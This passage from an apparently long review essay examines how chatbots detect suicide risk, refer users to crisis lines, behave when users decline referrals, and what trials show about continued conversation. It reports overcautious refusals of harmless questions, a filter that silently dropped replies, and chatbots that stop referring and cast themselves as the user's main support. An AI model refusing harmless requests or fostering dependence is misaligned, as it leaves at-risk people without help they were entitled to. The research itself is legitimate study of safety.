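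However, Ash could both ask the question and give the number. Withholding an answer is cautious when the answer could help someone come to harm, but withholding a public statistic protects nobody and may lead the user to conclude that the subject is forbidden. The clearest needless refusals came when the researchers asked for the best online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts. Ash answered directly 25% of the time, while the three GPT-5 models did so between 84% and 100% of the time.

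When a message disclosed suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Ash answered directly 93% of the time, compared with 80% for each of the GPT-5 models. The researchers tested Ash without its classifier, its banner or any system prompt, so the app may behave differently.

The ratings describe the questions, not the people who ask them. A student may ask a high-risk question for an essay, and a person in imminent danger may ask a harmless one. Even a perfect ranking of all 30 questions would show only that a model can recognise dangerous information.

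### Why most alarms can be wrong

In the earlier invented example of a million users, most alarms were wrong because the people at risk were rare. More generally, if *p* is the share of conversations that contain a genuine case, *s* the share of those cases that the classifier recognises and *f* the share of other conversations that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

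The Ash audit gives a realistic value for *f* of 0.84% (five in 594). For *s*, assuming 95% is safer than relying on six out of six. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 conversations, first at the 1% prevalence found in the random sample of Ash conversations and then at 0.1%, which may be closer to the rate for a general-purpose chatbot.

| Per 100,000 conversations | 1% prevalence | 0.1% prevalence |
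|---|---|---|
| Genuine cases | 1,000 | 100 |
| Recognised | 950 | 95 |
| Missed | 50 | 5 |
| False alarms | 833 | 841 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 53% | 10% |

Both columns show the same software. It raises about the same number of false alarms in a general-purpose chatbot as in a mental-health app, but the chatbot has only a tenth as many of the people it is meant to find. For half of the alarms to be right at 0.1% prevalence, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one conversation in 1,050, roughly a ninth of the judge's false-alarm rate.

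Other classifiers do worse. In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) trained two small classifiers for mental-health conversations at the company Sword Health. When the better one was set to recognise 95% of the messages that psychologists had marked as unsafe, it wrongly flagged 5.4% of the safe ones. If the table used that rate, about 15% of alarms would be right at 1% prevalence, and under 2% at 0.1% prevalence.

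Even this is generous, because the 5.4% applies to each message, and the test conversations averaged 17 user messages. If the errors were independent, about 61% of entirely safe conversations of that length would set off at least one false alarm. Errors within a conversation probably cluster, so the real share would be lower, but an application that locked the chat at the first flag would still lock out many people who were in no danger.

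The percentages in the table also overstate the probability of imminent danger. An alarm in the Ash audit counts as correct if the user mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and most people who do so are not about to act. The threshold formula requires the probability of imminent danger, which must be lower than 53% or 10%, but the audit gives no way to tell how much lower.

### What a single message gives away

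Explicit messages are the easiest to recognise, but some filters still miss many of them. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested general-purpose filters on messages that clinicians had labelled as crisis or non-crisis. OpenAI's moderation model caught 42% of the crises in one set and 88% in another. A filter that most of the researchers had built at their company, Verily, caught 99% and 98%.

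OpenAI's 42% looks worse than it is, because that set included abuse, neglect and psychosis, some of which the moderation model was never designed to detect. Verily's filter had an easy first test, because the messages without a crisis concerned matters such as appointments, insurance and diet. Its false alarms rose from under 1% on that set to 14% on the second. At that rate, if 2% of messages were crises, only about one alarm in eight would be right. Nelson and colleagues conclude that even the best filters need a person to check their alarms.

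Products can also miss explicit statements. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* describes a February 2026 evaluation led by researchers at Mount Sinai in New York. They found that OpenAI's health product triggered crisis alerts inconsistently when users described specific plans to harm themselves.

Indirect messages are harder. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on about 2,000 messages from public mental-health datasets, with no earlier conversation for context. The models usually responded well to explicit disclosures. GPT-4o mini, one of the five, also acted as the judge and rated between 0.26% and 2.79% of each model's replies as harmful. The rates were higher for self-harm, reaching 17.5% for Grok 4 Fast, the worst performer.

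All five models did poorly when someone asked for dangerous information without saying why. They often gave a neutral, factual answer, although the researchers note that the models could label the same kind of message as a sign of crisis. Recognising danger and acting on it are evidently separate abilities, so a company that tests only its classifier will miss these failures.

Four experts sorted 206 messages into six kinds of crisis or none, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They seldom disagreed about suicidal thoughts. Most of their disagreements were about whether anxiety or risky behaviour was a crisis. When one expert saw an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time. Experts can therefore recognise the subject of a message more consistently than its urgency, and software trained on their labels will have the same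 weakness.

A filter can also check the chatbot's replies. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three general moderation systems on 258 counselling transcripts and compared the results with their own labels. Google's ShieldGemma recognised 3% of the harmful or inappropriate therapist replies, OpenAI's moderation model 9% and Meta's Llama Guard 34%. The study did not measure what share of suicidal users the filters detect.

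Llama Guard led mostly because it flagged 28% of everything. About nine in ten of those flags were for giving specialised advice, which is a large part of a counsellor's work. After accounting for false alarms, all three systems did little better than chance. The argument that a chatbot should stop when it has begun to do harm depends on a separate system noticing the harm, and these three would usually miss it.

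### What the rest of the conversation adds

Context can reverse the meaning of a message. One Ash user had explained a private code of shapes and colours, whose colours showed how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier detected nothing, but the conversational model used the earlier explanation and gave crisis resources.

Context can also show that an alarming message is harmless. Farinhas and colleagues gave their classifier the earlier conversation along with each new message, so that it could distinguish a current intention from a metaphor or an old trauma. They treat even passive ideation as safe to discuss when the person has strong reasons to live. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), a test of crisis detection, labels crises as past or present because the two call for different responses.

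Risk can also change during a conversation. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) sets out a test that grades every user message on a five-level scale: no risk, early signs, suicidal thoughts, planning and action. A chatbot that notices most of the risky messages but misses one about planning or action cannot get the top rating. The rule is sensible because an average over 20 messages could otherwise hide the most serious failure.

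In a study of Sona, a purpose-built mental-health chatbot, *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) tested a classifier based on Claude Opus 4.7 on whole conversations. The classifier recognised all 58 dialogues in which experts had found ongoing active suicidal ideation and wrongly flagged two of 309 that contained no warning sign. These near-perfect results exclude the ambiguous dialogues in between, where a classifier would have most trouble. Sona also runs the classifier only after a conversation ends, when it has the whole transcript but can no longer change what the chatbot writes.

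A single conversation also cannot reveal a user's decline over several weeks. MindGuard does not follow a user from one session to the next. Sona's classifier receives summaries of up to five earlier conversations, but is allowed to raise an alert only on evidence from the current one.

### What people find when they ask

The Sona study is the best available evidence on how much danger an alarm indicates, because clinicians tried to contact everyone who set one off. In April 2026, 624 adults answered a standard depression questionnaire in the app. One item asks how often, in the past two weeks, they have had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. The 81 people who gave any answer other than "not at all" saw crisis resources and then got a phone call, on average 11 minutes later.

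Clinicians reached 25 of the 81, and 22 agreed to answer the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions, four questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. Anyone who answers yes to any of them is then asked whether they are thinking of suicide now. Seven people answered yes to at least one, and none of them was thinking of suicide at the time of the call.

In July the researchers recruited 650 more people, all with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, and added the conversation classifier. Over 30 days, 172 people set off 284 alerts, of which 50 came from conversations. Clinicians could now send text messages as well, and they reached 73 of the 172. They completed 71 assessments, some of them with the same person more than once:

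| Result of the assessment | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Negative on all four questions | 30 | 42% |
| Positive, but no current thoughts of suicide | 40 | 56% |
| Positive, with current thoughts of suicide | 1 | 1% |

One in 71 is 1.4%, with a 95% confidence interval that reaches 7.6%, still below the 9.2% threshold for ending a conversation in the earlier hypothetical example. On this evidence, an application that locked the chat at every alert would almost always lock out someone who was not in imminent danger.

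The 30 negative results were not all ordinary false alarms. The questionnaire covers two weeks and includes passive ideation, so a person could answer it truthfully and feel better before the call. Some participants may also have wanted to end the call. The app had warned them that certain answers could lead to a call from a clinician, and the researchers suspect that some played down their thoughts as a result.

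The bigger gap is the 99 people whom nobody reached in the second phase. They may have been busy, or they may have avoided the call because they were in a worse state than those who answered. Fifty-five of them kept talking to the chatbot, Sona, afterwards, so it could have asked them the screening questions itself. Glasner and colleagues suggest studying that option.

The one acute case shows how hard it is even for a trained person to tell remote risk from imminent danger. This participant set off an alert at the start of the study and did not respond to calls, emails or texts. A month later the participant set off another, replied by text, and described current suicidal thoughts and concrete plans. The clinician could not reach the emergency contact and asked the county crisis service for a welfare check. When the police arrived, the participant denied any intention to die and was not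 taken to hospital. The danger may have passed, or the participant may have been willing to tell a clinician about it by text but not the police in person.

Seven participants who had set off alerts gave interviews. Several found the contact reassuring, and several were surprised by it, including some who remembered the warning. Clinicians provided round-the-clock coverage only on weekdays, and eight of the 50 conversation alerts came at a weekend.

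### The limits of clinical prediction

Clinicians are the usual standard for judging the software, but they are a weak standard for prediction. Nelson and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that clinicians detect crises "only slightly better than chance". That claim is too sweeping for cases where patients state a plan, but it fits the low-risk ratings, described earlier, that many patients received before they died by suicide.

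Because suicide is rare, even an accurate method of predicting it would produce mostly false alarms, whether a clinician or a classifier used it. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues report that almost 50,000 Americans died by suicide in 2022, or about 15 in every 100,000 people. If someone could predict those deaths a year ahead as accurately as the classifier in the worked example recognises conversations, they would correctly identify 14 of the 15 and wrongly identify about 840 other people. Fewer than one warning in 50 would be right. No clinician or program is known to come close to that accuracy in predicting suicide.

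A chatbot needs to know only what the user is thinking of doing in the next few hours, which the user often knows. A single message can reveal this if the user states a plan outright. Otherwise, it shows only that the subject has come up, which is enough to justify showing a banner and asking a question.

The whole conversation can show whether the user is describing the past, writing fiction or getting worse, and so whether the chatbot should ask again or have a human reviewer read the exchange. But the software can still only guess at an intention the user has not expressed.

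An application can check directly whether a user intends to act soon only by asking a follow-up question. If the user says they mean to act tonight, that is better evidence than any classifier score. A denial is much weaker evidence, and if the user doesn't answer, the application has learned almost nothing.

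## Whether crisis referrals lead people to help

A chatbot that detects signs of danger nearly always tells the user to contact someone else. People who want chatbots to stop early rely mainly on that advice to get users help, and people who want chatbots to keep talking also expect them to give it. But a phone number helps only if the user is willing to call, gets through and finds the call worth making. Researchers have often tested whether chatbots give the number but have seldom checked what users do with it.

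### Two studies that seem to disagree

In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026). They ran 150 with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each conversation began with one of 15 statements that clinicians adapted from the Columbia scale. Five expressed a wish to be dead, five expressed thoughts of killing oneself, and five announced an intention to do it, usually that day.

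Every conversation included a referral, which California law has required of companion chatbots since January 2026. The referral came in the first reply in 99.7% of conversations. Nearly all first referrals named a specific resource, such as a crisis line, and 73% of first replies also asked about the user's safety.

Nix (2026) reported in TIME on October 9, 2026, what sounds like the opposite. In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix wrote that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. The description fits a study that Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models, released the same month.

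*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. An AI model drafted a checklist for each conversation, and the clinicians and counsellors revised it and weighted its items by importance. The items included recognising the crisis, calming the user and giving the right resources. Three AI models scored the replies, and their majority verdicts agreed with individual clinicians slightly more closely than the clinicians agreed with one another. The best model earned 88.4% of the weighted points and the median model 71.4%.

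In 36,337 conversations, the models satisfied every item about recognising the crisis, but they missed at least one item about resources in 35.3% of those conversations.

A reply could give the 988 number and still fail because the clinician had also wanted a particular service or safety step. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these failures and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help at some point, but only 82% did so in the final reply. If the sample is typical, models offered no route to a person at any point in about 2% of the conversations in which they fully recognised the crisis (5.5% of 35.3%), and offered none in the final reply in about 6%.

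The two studies, then, nearly agree on whether chatbots refer people at all. The remaining gap probably comes from their methods. Nepal and colleagues used blunt statements and counted any suggestion to contact any person, including a friend. The Scale AI conversations include hints, eating disorders and psychosis, and a referral counted only if it came in the last reply. In about a fifth of the multi-turn failures in the sample, the chatbot had mentioned a route to help earlier but left it out of the last reply. Repeating a helpline number is worthwhile in a worsening crisis, even though the user still has it from earlier.

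The stricter measure also has a weakness, because a long reply has more chances to satisfy a checklist, even though someone in acute distress may not read it all. The model that led on five of the seven kinds of item wrote replies with a median length of 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models. A rough adjustment for length would drop it from first place to seventh.

Rein and colleagues also report two findings that are more worrying than the headline figure. Scores barely changed with urgency, from 70.0% when the user was planning to harm themselves to 71.9% when the user was already acting. One model, as served by its provider, also returned no reply in 7.5% of conversations, including 34.2% of those in which the user grew more agitated but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. The provider's filter seems to have reacted more to agitation than to danger. A test that checks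 only for harmful replies would count each missing reply as a success.

Older models offered less practical help in tests. Santos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical safety of large language models*, scored 180 single replies from six models and found that most expressed empathy but few consistently offered practical support or kept the conversation open. Many of their prompts concerned abuse, psychosis or threats to other people, so we can't tell how much referrals for suicide have improved by comparing these scores with the 2026 results.

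### What chatbots do when the user says no

Nepal and colleagues focused mainly on what happens after the first referral. Whenever a reply recommended outside help, the scripted user declined with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". This continued until a reply contained no referral or the user had refused ten times. The user then asked to change the subject and sent a series of remarks about medieval history.

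The researchers measured persistence, meaning the number of user refusals after which a chatbot still recommended outside help. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest average, at 9.94, and Claude Opus 5.5 the lowest, at 0.01. Eight chatbots stopped recommending help after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In 27% of all conversations, the chatbot still recommended help after the tenth refusal.

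The table shows seven of the chatbots. The first and last columns of figures give shares of conversations, and the middle two give shares of the replies that followed a refusal.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Asked about safety | Offered to keep talking | Referred again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 11.0% | 26.3% | 82.0% |
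| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 94.6% | 89.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 99.2% | 94.6% | 54.7% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0% | 98.4% | 100% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 83.5% | 97.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 76.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated the referral almost endlessly and rarely asked whether the user was safe or offered to keep talking. Although the user can still send messages, this is not very different for them from a locked chat.

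DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped suggesting outside help but kept talking, and it almost never suggested help again. Across the 17 chatbots, those that stopped referring sooner were much more likely to present themselves as the user's support (a correlation of −0.80). In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis line numbers for two countries. After the user refused once, it wrote, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." The reply also asked about the user's safety but no longer mentioned anyone else who could help.

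A model can both ask about safety and give a crisis referral. GPT-5.6 Luna did both in most of its replies, and nearly always advised the user to put anything dangerous out of reach. After the user had changed the subject to castles, it still asked about safety in 91% of its replies. Some people would find that reassuring and others maddening.

The persistence score is harsher than it looks, because the script changed the subject at the first reply without a referral. A chatbot that left out the number for one message to ask why the user didn't want to call would score zero, with no chance to offer it again before the subject changed. Claude Opus 5.5 has the lowest score, yet it raised outside help again in 76% of conversations after the change of subject. DeepSeek did so in only 1.3%, which is better evidence of giving up.

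The severity of the risk the user expressed made less difference than the choice of chatbot. Chatbots refused an average of 3.0 times when the user expressed a wish to be dead and 4.3 times when the user announced an intention to die. Severity mattered more after the change of subject, when chatbots gave a referral again in 40% of conversations where the user had expressed a wish to be dead and 68% of those where the user had announced an intention to die.

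Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get outside help, only 173, or 2%, asked what stood in the way. This is the clearest failure in the study, because gatekeeper training focuses mostly on this step. Programmes such as Question, Persuade, Refer train members of the public to raise the subject openly, persuade the person to get help and put them in touch with it. Persuading mostly means finding out why someone is reluctant and dealing with the reason. The Czech woman who had already called a crisis line, and found that it had not helped, needed a different answer from someone who has no phone or is afraid of the police. A chatbot addresses none of these obstacles by repeating the number or by no longer giving it.

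Gatekeepers are also supposed to lead the person to help without becoming their main source of it. The warmest replies in the study did not meet that standard when they were most welcome.

In all five product lines where the researchers could compare two versions, the newer one persisted less. Persistence fell by about half in OpenAI's two lines and slightly in Gemini Flash. The two Claude lines had started close to zero. Nepal and colleagues cannot explain the trend, and warn against assuming that a newer model is safer. But the newer versions of GPT Sol and Claude Opus returned to the referral more often after the change of subject than the versions they replaced. Nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be, so a lower score is not necessarily worse.

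Several features of the study limit what it shows about real users. The scripted user gave the same refusals in the same order whatever the chatbot wrote, whereas real people explain themselves, soften or lose their temper. One refusal said the chatbot was the only one the user could talk to, which encourages a supportive answer. The researchers also tested the models through a developers' interface, without the instructions, classifiers and banners that companies add to their apps, so an app might still display a crisis number after the model had stopped mentioning it. An AI model coded most of the content, and the team checked it against one person's coding of 100 replies.

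Most importantly, no people took part. A tenth referral may persuade someone whom the first nine did not, or it may make them close the app.

### How many people make contact

Search advertisements are the closest thing to a chatbot's referral for which researchers have counted calls. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) describes a campaign that ran in the United States for 16 days in 2019. When someone searched for certain phrases connected with suicide, Google showed an advertisement that led to a page with the national hotline number. Google displayed it 16,505 times, people clicked 664 times, and 101 calls followed. This amounts to one call for 15% of clicks and 0.6% of displays, at a cost of $13.57 a call.

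The 0.6% is not the share of suicidal people who called, because one person may have seen the advertisement many times and some searchers were probably students, journalists or worried relatives. The figure also does not measure how many callers reached a counsellor.

The researchers call their study a randomised trial, but they randomised only the page people saw after clicking the advertisement. In a second campaign, in Australia in 2022, half of the people who clicked saw a general page and half saw one designed for their age group. By the published counts, about 25% of visitors to the general page engaged with it, compared with 21% for the tailored pages. Staying for two minutes was enough to count as engaging. Everyone in both campaigns had seen an advertisement, so neither campaign can show how many callers would have found the number without one.

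A smaller share of clicks led to conversations at a Canadian service. According to *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec’s Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* (2024), 1.93% of clicks on its advertisements about suicide led to a crisis chat, compared with 0.38% of clicks on its advertisements about anxiety and depression.

The best-known experiment on referrals took place on Koko, an app where anonymous users help one another reframe stressful situations. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (2019), Jaroszewski, Morris (a co-founder of Koko) and Nock studied 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis. All the users saw a list of crisis services. The app also asked those in the treatment group how likely they were to try one. Those who did not answer "very likely" could tap on a worry, such as the fear that someone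 would call the police, and read two or three sentences about it.

About half a day later, 48.9% of the treatment group said they had used one of the services, compared with 39.8% of the control group. These percentages cover only the 652 people who answered the follow-up questions. If everyone who did not answer had used none of the services, the shares would be 20.5% and 16.1%. This cautious assumption is reasonable because the people who did not answer were slightly more likely to have been at high risk.

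Only 21.8% had said they were very likely to use the services, though the figure is roughly a third in Insel's summary of the trial. Of the people who had said they were very likely to, 69% later reported using the services, but so did 43% of those who had said it was not likely. Stated intentions are therefore a poor guide to what people later report, in both directions.

The reports may also be unreliable, and the trial had no record of calls to check them against. Among users who had told the app that it had misunderstood them and they were not in crisis, 41% of those who answered the follow-up said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues infer that some of these people were in crisis after all. It is just as possible that some had not used a service and tapped "yes" to please the app or make the question go away.

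A later Dutch trial did record what people did next. About 3,800 people each month complete an online self-test run by the national helpline, 113 Suicide Prevention. Around 70% of them have severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) tested Koko's idea on 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts who had not said they were very likely to get in touch. Everyone chose a reason for hesitating to contact the helpline. Half then read a message addressing that reason, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help, and the other half read the usual general advice.

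Afterwards, people who had read the tailored message rated themselves as more likely to contact the helpline later. But when the screen offered them a button for the helpline and a button to leave, 33.1% chose the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who had read the general advice. That difference is well within chance, so measuring only stated intention would have made the tailored message look more effective than it was at getting people to choose the helpline.

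The table sets out the results by what each study measured, from intention to contact.

| What the researchers measured | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Said they were "very likely" to use a service | Koko | 21.8% |
| Said afterwards that they had used one, after seeing only the list | Koko | 39.8% of those who answered, 16.1% of everyone |
| Clicked a link to the helpline after general advice | Dutch self-test | 35.7% of those who finished |
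| Called from the page | US search advertisements | 15% of clicks |
| Started a crisis chat | Quebec advertisements | 0.38% to 1.93% of clicks |

These percentages have different denominators, so they cannot be read as steps in a single decline. They do show how little anyone has verified. The Dutch helpline is anonymous and cannot match its visitors to its callers, so a click on its link does not prove that the person spoke to a counsellor. In the Sona study, clinicians made the calls themselves and so knew whether they had succeeded, but they reached fewer than half of the people who had set off alerts.

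The earlier threshold calculation assumed that giving someone a phone number has about a tenth of the benefit of connecting them to help. Koko's cautious figure of 16% is close to that. Using 16% would lower the threshold for ending a chat rather than replying as usual from about 9% to 6%, if ending the chat does not harm people in danger. It would not strengthen the case for ending a chat over adding a referral and continuing, because the user sees the same phone number either way.

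*A Qualitative Investigation of Preparedness for the Launch of 988* (2023) summarises earlier research finding that crisis lines can reduce distress and suicidal thinking, and that many callers follow up the referrals they receive. In one American study listed in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (2026), 44% of callers whom the national Lifeline had referred to mental health care used it. Callers with health insurance were more likely to do so.

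### Why people in danger decline

People with suicidal thoughts tend to refuse or avoid help, often more strongly as the thoughts get worse. Psychologists call this help negation. One proposed explanation, which Jaroszewski and colleagues describe, is that acute distress narrows a person's thinking, so that avoiding everyone looks like the best solution. If that is right, people are least able to act on a referral when they are in acute distress.

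Studies of online referrals give this idea mixed support. In the Australian search campaign, people who typed explicit statements about wanting to die clicked on the advertisement 3.5% of the time, compared with 5.1% for people who searched for related troubles such as debt or loneliness and 6.3% for people who searched for help. But those who clicked after an explicit search were more likely to use the page, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

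In the Koko trial, users at high risk were as likely as others to say they would use a crisis service, and in the Dutch trial the severity of suicidal thoughts did not predict who clicked on the link. Both trials recruited people who had already opened an app or a website to deal with their distress, so they left out anyone who avoids help. The Dutch trial also excluded everyone below the cut-off for severe thoughts, so it could only compare people within the severe range.

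People in great distress call crisis lines more than others because they have more reason to. *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* (2026) cites a 2023 national survey in which 6% of adults with serious recent distress had used 988 for themselves, compared with 0.2% of those with none. Even in the seriously distressed group, the great majority had not used it.

The reasons people give are more useful to a chatbot than the general tendency. Among the Koko users who thought they were unlikely to use a crisis service, 53% just wanted to chat, 43% did not want the police called, 31% thought their thoughts were too intense and 20% did not trust professionals (they could choose more than one answer). In the Dutch trial, people most often said their problems were not serious enough, although everyone who gave this reason had scored in the severe range.

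Someone who writes "no thanks" to a helpline may think their problems are too small for it or their thoughts too frightening, so the chatbot has to ask why. Neither trial proves that a good answer to that reason would change what the person does. Koko's results do not show whether the explanations helped or whether being asked was enough, and the Dutch messages had no detectable effect on clicks. Nepal and colleagues cite a review which found that other programmes encouraging people to seek help improved attitudes on average but did not change behaviour.

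### When a crisis line sends the police

The fear of a police visit has some basis. If a counsellor believes a caller is about to die and cannot persuade them to accept help, the crisis line may ask emergency services to find them, a practice called active rescue.

Koko told users in 2017 that visits happen in less than 1% of cases. The article on the trial gives no source for the figure, which predates 988 and does not separate visits callers agreed to from those they did not. If the figure is right, visits without consent would be rarer still. The 2026 study of Californians' views reports that 988 received more than ten million calls, texts and chats in its first two years, so a rate of 1% would mean about 100,000 visits.

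An average over all callers may also falsely reassure those most likely to worry about a visit, the callers in imminent danger. If they make up 5% of callers and receive every visit, an overall rate of 1% means that one in five of them is visited.

Supporters of sending someone to a caller without consent argue that death is irreversible, and that a counsellor who has failed to persuade the caller may have no other way to keep them alive. Opponents argue that a visit can do serious harm. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* (2025) lists arrests, injuries and shootings among the outcomes when the police respond to people in crisis. Its evidence comes from emergency calls in general, many of them about people who needed no immediate medical help, so it cannot give the risk of a visit that a crisis line requests.

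Emergency visits to callers may also lead to deaths that nobody counts. A crisis line can record the callers an ambulance reached in time, but not the people who never called because they were afraid of who might come. Four in ten Koko users who were reluctant to use a crisis service gave this reason, which suggests that the uncounted group could be large, though some of them would not have called anyway.

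A chatbot cannot settle this dispute, but it can answer the user's question honestly. It should not promise that the police will never come or let the user believe that they always do. It can explain that such visits are uncommon, that a counsellor may ask for one if a life seems to be in immediate danger, and that the user can ask about the policy at the start of the call. If the user still refuses, they may accept help from a friend, a relative or a therapist.

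### Staying until somebody answers

Most chatbots refer people by giving them a number and leaving them to make contact themselves. In a warm handoff, whoever makes the referral stays with the person until the next helper takes over. A chatbot could do this by asking the user's permission, opening a chat with a crisis counsellor in the same window and passing on a short summary that the user has approved, so that they don't have to start again with a stranger. It would keep its own conversation open until the counsellor replied, and ask the next day how things went. Insel would add navigators who book appointments, and a way to alert a human when someone is at high risk.

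Crisis referrals plausibly lead people to help, but the evidence is indirect. The closest experiment took place in hospital emergency departments, where a remote behavioural health team offered help to patients in a mental health crisis. *Effect of a Virtual Patient Navigation Program on Behavioral Health Admissions* (2020) reports that hospital admissions fell by eight percentage points. The trial was designed to detect a fall of 15 points, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Patients also had fewer self-harm encounters over the next 45 days. However, these patients had already reached a hospital, whereas a chatbot user may not have contacted anyone for help.

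Sona's clinicians could not reach most users after an alert, so it is probably better to bring in the counsellor while the user is still typing. In the Dutch trial, about a third of a reluctant group clicked through to the helpline when the last screen offered a single button for it, whereas fewer than a tenth of ordinary test-takers open the contact page. The two groups differ in other ways, because the trial counted only volunteers who had finished it, but removing a step may still get more people to help than a better argument for calling would. A company could test this cheaply by randomly assigning users to see either a phone number or a button that opens a live chat. The crisis line would need to confirm how many people in each group had reached a counsellor.

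A working handoff also requires an available counsellor. If 16% to 18% of ChatGPT's users are American, as Insel assumes, and they resemble users elsewhere, then about 240,000 to 270,000 of the at least 1.5 million people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week are American. In its first two years, 988 handled an average of about 100,000 calls, texts and chats a week. If one in five of those Americans accepted a handoff, 988 would have about 50,000 more conversations a week, a 50% increase, although some of those people would have called anyway. Without more counsellors, a smoother handoff could move users from a chatbot that answers at once to a queue.

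## Whether continued conversation helps or harms people at risk

If a user declines a referral, or no counsellor is free, the chatbot must either continue the conversation or end it. The better choice depends on how continuing would affect the person over the next hours and weeks. Clinical trials have measured how people's symptoms change when they use a supervised chatbot, and simulations have examined what chatbots write to invented users.

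### The Therabot trial

Dartmouth's purpose-built application, Therabot, was the first generative therapy chatbot tested in a clinical trial, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They divided participants into three groups, for major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and then randomly assigned them to Therabot or a waiting list. Therabot users could answer the app's prompts about how they felt or start a conversation themselves.

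Among Therabot users, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31% and eating-disorder concerns by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot users improved more than people on the waiting list on all three. As in other waiting-list trials, natural recovery, attention and hope probably account for part of the improvement.

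The trial provides much less evidence about suicide. Heinz and colleagues grouped people by diagnosis, not by suicide risk, and the main results are symptom scores. The trial was also far too small to compare suicide attempts. If one participant in 100 had made an attempt during the trial, there would have been about two attempts across both groups. Relieving depression may well reduce the risk of suicide over time, but an average improvement does not show what happened to a participant who wrote about dying.

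Jacobson's team monitored every message and could step in, so the trial tested a chatbot with human supervision. According to Dartmouth, the researchers warned that generative chatbots can become dangerous to users in crisis without clinician oversight. The results therefore support continuing a conversation when someone is monitoring it, which is seldom true of general-purpose chatbots. Heinz and colleagues also distinguish Therabot from companion chatbots, which they describe as "not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms".

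Later research has not filled the gap. Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, still call the evidence from randomised trials of generative therapy chatbots preliminary. SmarterArticles' blog post *The Unproven Cure* (2026) discusses a widely quoted figure, also cited by Suhas and colleagues, that only 16% of interventions using such chatbots have been rigorously tested to see whether they work. The post also describes an August 2026 review in *npj Digital Medicine* of 119 papers on the harms of these chatbots. The reviewers listed 22 kinds of harm but concluded that nobody knows how often hallucination, bias or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) occurs in this setting, or how much it affects users.

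The Sona study included people with suicidal thoughts, and some kept talking to the chatbot after an alert. But the researchers tested detection and follow-up, so their results do not show whether those further conversations helped.

### Simulated users in an 810-conversation audit

It would be unethical to leave people in danger with a chatbot just to see what happens, so many researchers use software to play the user. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, a paper in *Nature Medicine*, gave each simulated user a psychological vulnerability and something to seek from the chatbot. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. The users sought one of six things:

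- confirmation of a harmful belief;
- reassurance that would let them avoid something they feared;
- a close, dependent relationship with the chatbot;
- agreement that their symptoms were nothing to worry about;
- permission for a risky action, or help with it;
- admiration for their suffering or extreme state of mind.

Combining these produced 30 profiles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user in 810 conversations, three for each profile with each of nine chatbots. It was told to draw out a safety failure without asking for self-harm instructions. A conversation ended when the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed, or after ten exchanges. Other AI models scored the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

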